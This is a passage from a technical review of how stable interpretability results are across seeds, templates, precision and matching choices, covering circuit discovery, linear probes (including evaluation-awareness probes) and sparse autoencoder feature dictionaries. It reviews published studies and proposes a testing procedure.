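| Méloux and colleagues | Prompts, wording, method settings, models | Training seed | Prompt sample × method settings |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompt batches, templates, scoring rule, models | Trained weights, type of intervention | Template × type of intervention |
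| Anani and colleagues | Examples in the dataset, discovery methods, models | Trained weights | Dataset edits × training seed |

For circuits, measuring the interaction between prompt samples and method settings would take fairly little compute. Méloux and colleagues resampled prompts only with the default settings and did not test whether circuits built from exact scores would be more stable, so it remains unclear how much of the instability comes from the approximation and how much from real differences between prompts. A researcher could take four templates, draw five batches of prompts from each, and score every batch with both EAP-IG and CEAP, which makes 40 runs on one model. Keeping the edge scores from before the cutoff would let the researcher estimate separate variances for templates, batches and scoring rules. Adding exact scores for a few hundred edges would show how much of the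 error both approximations share.

None of the three circuit studies retrained a model with a new seed. In Swamy's comparison, retraining was by far the larger source of variation. If the same holds for circuits, a circuit that passes every test on one set of weights could still be specific to that training run.

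## Testing the stability of probes

A linear probe classifies an input by computing a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector and comparing the sum to a threshold. The vector of weights is the probe's direction. Researchers can test the stability of the probe's accuracy on a test set, its direction, or its classification of a single input. Stable accuracy matters most for claims that a layer contains certain information, for example about grammar. Steering a model by adding the direction to its activations requires a stable direction, and using the probe to flag dangerous requests requires stable classifications.

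### Why accuracy is more stable than direction

Refitting a probe usually changes its accuracy little. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) reports a test of this on diffusion models, which generate images. The researchers trained each probe three times, each time with a new random seed and a new subset of the training data, and tested it on the same images. The standard deviation of accuracy was typically under 0.8 percentage points and never above 3.6. With only three fits, the formula used for these figures understates the spread by nearly a fifth, but the variation is still small.

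Probes can point in very different directions and still be highly accurate. Suppose the activations of two classes have means of +2 and −2 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A probe that points along this axis classifies almost every input correctly. A probe tilted by 60 degrees has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the first one, but it still classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly because the class means are two standard deviations from its threshold. The tilted probe would get a perfect score on a test set of 16 examples about 69% of the time.

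If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, the examples can't determine the probe's direction. With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,984 independent directions are at right angles to all the training examples. Changing the weights along any of these doesn't change any training score. Many planes therefore separate the two classes equally well, and the one that training produces depends on the starting weights, the algorithm and the particular examples.

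In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns, such as care and fairness, at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. Each concern had 32 training pairs and eight test pairs, with a moral sentence and a matched neutral one in each pair. For every concern, the probes reached 100% accuracy at one or more layers, and no probe fell below 87.5%. However, even a perfect score on the 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

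Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 bootstrap samples of the 32 pairs, retrained the probe on each, and compared the new direction with the one from the full data. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 across layers and concerns. Reblitz-Richardson counts values above 0.8 as stable. By that standard, most directions from the first six layers are unstable, and all but one from the last ten are stable.

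This test is fairly lenient, because every bootstrap sample is drawn from the full set of pairs. If two bootstrap directions each have a similarity of 0.8 with the full-data direction and deviate from it independently, their similarity with each other is only 0.64. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions would have a similarity near zero, and directions for different concerns had an average similarity of about 0.26. The directions are stable enough to tell the concerns apart, but probably not to compare the angles between them precisely.

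The seed also affected the angles. When Reblitz-Richardson tracked the directions over the model's training without fixing the probe's seed, the average similarity between concerns jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28. Fixing the seed removed the jumps and left the accuracy curve unchanged. But it also made the seed a hidden facet, so averaging over several seeds would be safer.

Changing the method or the dataset altered the directions more than resampling did. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions without training a classifier, by subtracting the average neutral activation from the average moral one. These had a similarity of 0.67 to 0.72 with the trained directions. In a 7B model, directions from an independently written set of scenarios, with only five per concern, had a similarity of 0.07 to 0.21 with those from the original sentences. All six values were positive, which Reblitz-Richardson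 takes as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not just the dataset. But the component shared by all the moral directions could produce this result by itself. Comparing the care direction from one dataset with the fairness direction from the other would show whether anything specific to care carried over.

Cosine similarity can understate how closely two probes agree, because it gives every dimension equal weight, including those in which activations hardly vary. Two directions that differ only in such dimensions will give nearly the same scores to every input. If the probe is only for reading activations, the correlation between the two sets of scores is more relevant. Cosine similarity matters more for steering, where the researcher adds the whole vector to the activations.

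Claims about the best layer for a probe are often unstable too. When accuracy is close to 100% at many layers, small errors determine which layer ranks first. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* that the most accurate layer changed with the probe's seed.

Comparing two probes takes more data than showing that one of them works. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed estimating how much is needed from a pilot study and a theoretical limit on how far a trained probe can be from the best possible one. Their worked example miscounts the possible probes. For a probe with 4,097 weights that can each take 2³² values, they multiply the two numbers instead of raising 2³² to the power of 4,097. With 65,536 training examples, they get a limit of 0.039 on the gap in accuracy. The correct count gives 1.7,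 which is useless because accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

Their simulations are a better guide. They repeatedly drew samples of test data and counted how often McNemar's test found a significant difference between two probes. The test uses only the inputs that exactly one of the probes got right. The dataset sizes they recommended did well on this check in the cases they studied.

### The smallest repeat error

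A probe can also rank new texts correctly but misclassify them at its original threshold. Reblitz-Richardson applied the moral probes to short stories about dilemmas. For every concern, the trained direction scored the moral text higher than its neutral partner in over 95% of pairs. But with the original thresholds, the loyalty and authority probes classified the texts little better than chance, because the scores had shifted overall.

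Verdicts can change even when the model, the probe and the input stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on the batch size, the number of inputs the hardware processes together. The size of the rounding errors depends on the numerical precision, the number of digits the computer keeps.

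In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much batch size and numerical precision affect probes' verdicts in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, then varied the batch size (4, 8 or 16) and the precision (one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats). The table shows how often a probe's verdict differed between two runs, depending on where it read the activations.

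| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | When the generated text matched | When it differed | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

About one verdict in 1,300 changed at the end of the prompt, where every run had processed the same text. When Khatri kept 32-bit precision and changed only the batch size, no verdict changed in 201,960 comparisons. Rounding matters more once the model starts writing, because it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the runs then continue with different text. In one of the 16-bit formats, changing the batch size made the runs diverge by the 20th token for 25% of inputs. Most of the changed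 verdicts came from cases like these, where the probe was classifying different text.

Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy. At the 20th token, about 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

The prompt figure of 0.08% is a reasonable estimate of the smallest error to expect when repeating a probe measurement on another computing setup. It is probably too low for many safety monitors, because both tasks were fairly easy and a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms may have more inputs close to its threshold. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study can't compare the effect of rounding with that of a new training seed. The repeated fits in *From Seeds to Semantics* suggest that refitting has a far larger effect, although the models and tasks were different.

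### One concept, 36 directions

The wording of the prompts can matter much more than any of this. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model internally represents that it is taking a test. Each probe direction is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that describe a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël measures how well this direction separates 400 other labelled texts using the AUROC, the probability that a random text from one class scores higher than a random text from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The model's score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

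Two earlier studies used probe scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and found opposite trends. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, paired each test description with each description of ordinary use, and put the same task texts into all 36 pairs. The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. For example, a description of a monitored trial gave a correlation of +0.94 when paired with an agent halfway through a job, but −0.82 when paired with a private chat.

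A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the 400 texts in half 20 times and recalculated the trend for each wording on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after the Spearman-Brown correction. The trend for each wording was therefore fairly repeatable, even though different wordings gave contradictory trends.

Across ten models, two probe directions from the same wording but different halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. A researcher who resampled only the task texts would have concluded that the direction was almost perfectly stable.

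Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, treating the models as the objects of measurement and the wordings and labelled texts as facets. Differences between models made up only 0.8% of the variance. For a single wording and a single sample of texts, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018, so by the attenuation formula the score's correlation with any other property of these models could not exceed about 0.13. With unlimited texts, the coefficient would rise only to 0.021, but with unlimited wordings it would reach 0.541. These figures imply that the interaction between model and wording accounted for more than a third of the variance.

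The 36 wordings combine only six descriptions of each kind, so they are not independent. Noël found that treating them as independent more than doubled the coefficient for the full design from its correct value of 0.257.

Four models from one family are too few for a precise coefficient, and if they hardly differ in evaluation awareness, even a good instrument would have a low coefficient. Noël repeated the analysis on two other families and found coefficients of 0.067 and 0.263 for one wording. These values are still low, but they differ so much that 0.018 should not be quoted as typical of such probes. With the variances from the second of these families, a coefficient of 0.80 would require about ten wordings.

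Details that researchers rarely report also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in choices such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging. When Noël added these versions to the analysis as another facet, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

A probe built from one template can still support a claim limited to that template, which treats the template as a fixed facet. It can't show that one model represents the concept more strongly than another. Researchers build directions for refusal and truthfulness in the same way, so those may have the same problem. Noël's directions were differences between averages, and the problem may be larger or smaller for probes that learn their weights. Averaging over many templates should help in either case, because it keeps the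 variance common to all wordings, about 27% in Noël's directions, and shrinks the rest.

### Control tasks

Stable accuracy may come from the probe's own ability to learn and not from anything useful in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They used probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined:

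selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate, but the large network could also learn nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

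Later work questioned how to interpret these differences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74% on the control task, although another test suggested the opposite. A probe may do well on a control task because the activations make each word easy to identify, so the result depends on the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises gets a worse result.

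Researchers still use control tasks, and design some of them to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

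Noël adapted the idea to evaluation awareness by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the test before averaging. The resulting directions contain no information about evaluation, but they reached 70% to 116% of the scores published in one of the earlier studies. One reason is that the 400 labelled texts differ in style. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993.

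In an analysis of seven models, Noël expressed each score relative to its control, a meaningless direction. This correction raised the reliability coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484 but did not make the scores more valid. Two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the control on average, so the corrected score partly measured how far a model fell below a meaningless direction.

A control with random labels can't establish that activations encode a property, though Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that they do. If the property always occurs with something else, a probe that detects the other thing will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so it will have high selectivity.

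### Equally accurate probes with different biases

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested whether probe scores change with attributes the probes are not meant to measure, which Klein calls nuisances. Suppose a probe is meant to measure whether a restaurant review praises the service, but its score is 1 for praising the service plus 0.5 for praising the food. Every review that praises the service scores at least 1 and every other review at most 0.5, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the score also changes when only the opinion of the food changes, so food sentiment is a nuisance.

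The study covered four pairs of target and nuisance in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein built 70 ordinary linear probes, using several fitting methods and settings at each of seven layers. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. Klein then tested the probes on texts that human writers or a language model had edited to change only the nuisance, keeping the edits that passed two other checks by language models. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

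The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation, such as "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
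| Negative product review | First person, such as "I" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to which probes were less sensitive. Its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

Most of the bias came from the probes' training data. Writing in the first person is unrelated to sentiment in natural reviews, but the probes picked it up at least as strongly as negation once the training data linked it to the target. When Klein trained them on data without this correlation, the average shift was at most 0.08 in either direction in every setting except the restaurant reviews. In the restaurant reviews, shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled. For Qwen, the typical average shift was 0.07, but the typical absolute shift was 0.25.

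A researcher can reduce the bias without using edited texts by choosing the probe that does best on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as biographies of male nurses. For the occupation probes on Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and the AUROC by only 0.001. The sensitivity fell to 0.03 when the candidates also included probes trained on activations with the nuisance direction removed. Accuracy on these texts isn't enough by itself, because a score that measured only the nuisance, with its sign reversed, would classify them all correctly.

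The edits are the weakest part of the evidence. Two other language models judged 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits faulty, often because they changed the strength of the opinion. Faulty edits do not as easily explain the large differences for food and gender, because Klein ranked the probes in much the same order with and without the filter. The test also covers only the nuisances that someone specified.

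### A procedure for testing a probe

1. **State the claim.** Decide whether it concerns accuracy, direction or verdicts, and which models, templates and kinds of text it covers. Record the layer, the tokens, the numerical precision and the batch size.
2. **Resample the training data.** Retrain the probe on at least 100 bootstrap samples, with a new seed each time, and keep matched sentences together. Test every version on the same held-out texts.
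3. **Rewrite the template.** Write about ten versions and vary both sides of the contrast. Rebuild the probe from each version with the same task texts, so that only the wording differs.
4. **Compare each output in its own terms.** Use the standard deviation for accuracy and cosine similarity for directions, with directions for other concepts as a baseline. For verdicts, count how many inputs change sides between versions, and compare this with the number that change when only the batch size or precision does.
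5. **Look for shortcuts.** Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer. Then name the likeliest nuisances, balance them in the training data where possible, and measure how far the score moves when only the nuisance changes.
6. **Report the results for every template, not just the average.** Give the spread over seeds and training samples separately from the spread over templates. If there was only one template, limit the claim to it.

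## Testing the stability of feature dictionaries

A researcher who retrains a probe for fairness can compare the new direction directly with the old one. But features in a dictionary come in no fixed order, so researchers have to match them across dictionaries before they can measure stability. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with the example of shuffling an SAE's features. The shuffled SAE computes the same function as the original and contains the same features, but comparing their weights position by position would make the two appear to have little in common.

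### From directions to a percentage

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines the activations that trigger it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The usual comparison has three or four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Pair the features. The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
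3. Count a pair as shared if its similarity reaches a threshold. Most studies use 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.
4. For the stricter test that Paulo and Belrose used, repeat the steps with the encoder directions and keep only the pairs that pass both times.

The pairing rule matters if a dictionary contains near-copies. Suppose features A1 and A2 have similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 with B1, and of 0.30 and 0.25 with B2. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both with B1 and counts both as shared. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.90 + 0.25 is more than 0.30 + 0.80. Only A1 then counts as shared, because the similarity between A2 and B2 is too low. In real dictionaries the two rules often agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the rules gave nearly identical sets of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

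The other choices can matter a great deal. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used three seeds to train SAEs on images of handwritten digits. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens of text with one trained on 500 million. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 GPT-2 SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both percentages in each row of the table are for the same dictionaries.

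| Study | Looser criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Jedryszek and Crook | 48.3% have a decoder similarity above 0.7 with some feature | 1.7% also have the same encoder and decoder partner, with both similarities above 0.7 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 66.6% have the same encoder and decoder partner | 2.2% also have both similarities above 0.7 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 75% average chance of reappearing in another run | 52% reappear in at least 95% of the other runs |

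The number of runs also affects measured stability. A feature with a 70% chance of reappearing in any one other dictionary has only a 49% chance of reappearing in both of two others. A study that requires a match in every run will therefore report lower stability as it adds runs, even if the features are no less stable.

Paulo and Belrose had good reason to choose a threshold of 0.7 because their similarities fell into a high group and a low group, with few in between. That gap doesn't always appear. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. Similarities between runs were clearly higher than those between unrelated features when k was 64 or 128, but the two distributions overlapped when k was 256. Setting the threshold from the similarities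 of unrelated features raised the share of matches at k = 256 from 1–4% to 13–15%, still far below the 66% or more at smaller k.

Dead features, which never activate, can also lower the percentage of stable features. At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead. Only 3.4% of all features were stable, compared with about 16% of the live ones. Both figures are worth reporting, because someone who wants to use the dictionary will ignore its dead features.

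### What the seed studies found

Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% came from a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs recovered the missing features only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and larger values of k, and higher after longer training.

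They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model truly uses. Their results show that one training run doesn't produce such a list, but they can't establish whether one exists, because SAE training has many local optima and different runs may miss the same list in different ways.

The design of the SAE also affects stability. A ReLU SAE sets negative feature activations to zero, and an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations keeps most of the others at zero. Paulo and Belrose found that these SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

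| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With about the same number of active features, the ReLU SAE is more stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. It is also more stable at about the same reconstruction quality (second and third rows), but it then needs almost three times as many active features.

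*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs were among the most consistent designs, and ordinary ReLU SAEs were less consistent. The paper averaged the similarities of all matched pairs instead of counting those above a threshold, and its ReLU SAEs had many features that rarely fired, which lowered the average. The model may matter too, since both comparisons that favoured ReLU used GPT-2. Training both designs on both models and scoring them with both measures would show which explanation is right.

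Studies of the same layer can report very different percentages of shared features. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features in a TopK SAE had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with a feature in each of two other runs. Jedryszek and Crook used a similar decoder rule on the same layer and found less than 10% for their standard TopK SAEs. Training length alone can produce a gap of this size. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A percentage of shared features is therefore hard to interpret without the training details.

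### Starting weights and data order

A method seed can control both the SAE's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights, as did Song and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues also kept the data order the same, so data order is a hidden facet in all four studies. Lim and colleagues warn that using the same data order probably makes dictionaries easier to match.

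Sharing the starting weights between runs can make dictionaries look more stable than they are. In an archetypal SAE, each decoder direction is a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the activations. Its developers reported unusually stable dictionaries, but they had started every run with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting directions and measured the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. After 50 million tokens, it was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. They also started ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared cluster centres, and these ended up closer together than the archetypal ones did, which indicates that the shared starting point had produced the stability.

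Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that begin far apart move towards each other. To demonstrate stabilization, researchers have to plot the distance between runs throughout training. They should also subtract the average activation before computing cosines, because a large component shared by all the directions would make them look similar even if they otherwise differ. In Pythia-160M, the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with each other before this correction and about zero after it.

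The same problem may affect the study by Ghosh and colleagues. They print three example pairs of features, each matching a feature from a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one from its counterpart trained on 500 million. In two of the three pairs, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. The runs probably started from the same weights, and some of the agreement about partners may be left over from that shared start. Published SAEs can share a starting point as well. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, began from one seed.

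### What stable and unstable features contribute

With 96 runs, Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate the stability of each feature. They took one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. If 76 did, the feature's estimated chance of reappearing was 80%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

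They then tested the effect of removing features. Unstable features fired on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable features reduced the variance explained far more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions far more when they put the reconstruction back into the model. A language model also wrote descriptions of the features. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

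The unstable features still had something in common across runs. Their decoder directions had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, compared with about 620 for the stable features. The main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. This comparison is better evidence of shared structure than overlap alone, because two random 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would also overlap considerably.

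To test whether this could explain instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly every time. The learned features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues stress that the experiment shows a possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

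Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict feature stability from a single SAE. They used six simple statistics, including how often a feature fires and how close its decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A classifier using all six separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics to that model's range. It could help someone choose features from a published SAE without training a second one, provided the SAE resembles those used to fit the classifier.

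### Two bases for one subspace

An example with four dimensions shows how matching can miss a shared subspace completely. Let the first dictionary contain four features, a1 to a4, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The second dictionary contains these four:

b1 = ½ (a1 + a2 + a3 + a4)

b2 = ½ (a1 − a2 + a3 − a4)

b3 = ½ (a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)

b4 = ½ (a1 − a2 − a3 + a4)

The signs form a Hadamard matrix, so the new features are at right angles to each other, and the factor of ½ gives each one a length of 1. The second dictionary is therefore a rotated version of the first. Every cosine between an a and a b is either 0.5 or −0.5, so all pairings are equally good in absolute value. None reaches 0.7, so the matching procedure counts 0% of the features as shared.

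But both dictionaries span the same four-dimensional subspace. The squared cosines between a1 and the four b features sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so a1 lies entirely in the space of the second dictionary. The same holds for a2, a3 and a4. A test that compared subspaces would therefore show perfect agreement. If the matching procedure used a threshold of 0.5 on the absolute cosine, the share of matched features would rise from 0% to 100%.

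One of the two dictionaries can be a better explanation than the other. Representing an activation equal to a1 takes one feature from the first dictionary but all four from the second. Representing a2 with the second dictionary would require negative amounts of b2 and b4, which SAEs don't allow. If the activations usually contain one a feature at a time, sparse training should favour the first dictionary. Different seeds will learn different bases only if the data don't clearly favour one. Finding a shared subspace therefore doesn't show that all of its bases are equally correct.

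### Matched features with different effects

The opposite error is also possible, because two features can point in nearly the same direction but fire on different inputs. This seems to be uncommon in language models. When Lim and colleagues compared the activations of stable features with those of their best matches in another run, the median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches.

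Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied a more demanding test to two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature and recorded how the network's output changed, then did the same with its match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. The share of matched pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or froze one sparse autoencoder's decoder directions at random values.

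Even among pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, between 11% and 41% failed. Li gives a formula for the error at the layer where the features act, before later layers process the change:

error = 1 + r² − 2 r c ρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across the inputs, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. For given values of c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². If the decoder similarity is exactly 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features' activations are perfectly proportional (ρ = 1). For the error to be as low as 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. A threshold of 0.7 may be enough to find a feature's counterpart, but it is too low to justify assuming that the counterpart will do the same thing.

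Checking the error at that layer takes less compute than running the rest of the network, and it correctly predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of pairs. Li's results come from vision models, and similar tests on language models would show how far those results generalise.

### Weight regularization

Researchers can also try to make SAEs more stable. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with an added penalty on the squared weights. By the strict criterion, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

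However, most features died under the penalty. With k at 40, all 16,384 features were live without the penalty, but only 1,699 were live with it. The percentage of live features that were shared rose from 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from about 330 to about 590. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by reducing the size of the dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones, but they didn't train one to check.

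They also tested steering with the features' decoder directions. Another language model judged whether the steered text had moved towards the feature's described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. But they steered only with features that had a valid description. All 300 of the ordinary features they sampled had one, but 115 of the 300 regularized features did not. Counting those 115 as failures lowers the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%, which is not clearly better than 6.3%. The penalty may produce some features that are easier to steer with, but a random live feature from the regularized SAE may be hardly more useful than one from the ordinary SAE.

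### Consistency as a goal

Song and colleagues argue that SAE researchers should treat consistency as a main criterion for judging dictionaries. If features change from run to run, other teams can't easily replicate findings about them, and researchers have to label each new dictionary from scratch. Closely matched features also tend to mean the same thing. When a language model rated the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

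Others think a useful decomposition is enough. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition becomes more useful when its parts are stable, and that claims about safety or causes need a measured level of stability. That requirement is too strict for some purposes, such as steering a model with one published SAE. Ghosh and colleagues also found that an SAE can be useful even when few of its features recur. Their SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, although only 2.2% of its features met the strict criterion. Stability matters more to someone who wants to reuse labels across dictionaries, or to claim that a feature belongs to the model rather than to one SAE.

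It is unclear whether training for consistency makes dictionaries more correct or only makes them agree. Song and colleagues cite a theorem that any two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, if three conditions hold. Both must reconstruct the data perfectly with k features at a time, no two sparse combinations of features can give the same activation, and the data must cover enough combinations. For the last condition, the version they use requires k times as many data points as the square of the number of possible sets of k features. Their smallest artificial example, with 16 features and k = 3, would need about 940,000 data points, and they used 50,000. Training can still succeed with less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Real SAEs also fail the first condition, because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

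In that example, TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, and ReLU SAEs had 0.63. The data had only eight dimensions, so the closest of 16 random directions to a true feature would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it. The ReLU score may therefore be no better than chance.

Dictionaries can also match the true features closely yet differ between training runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with 80 true ones. The 80 learned features that best matched the true ones had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs, measured across all 160 features, was only 0.77. Much of the disagreement between runs could therefore come from the 80 spare features, which have no unique target to converge on.

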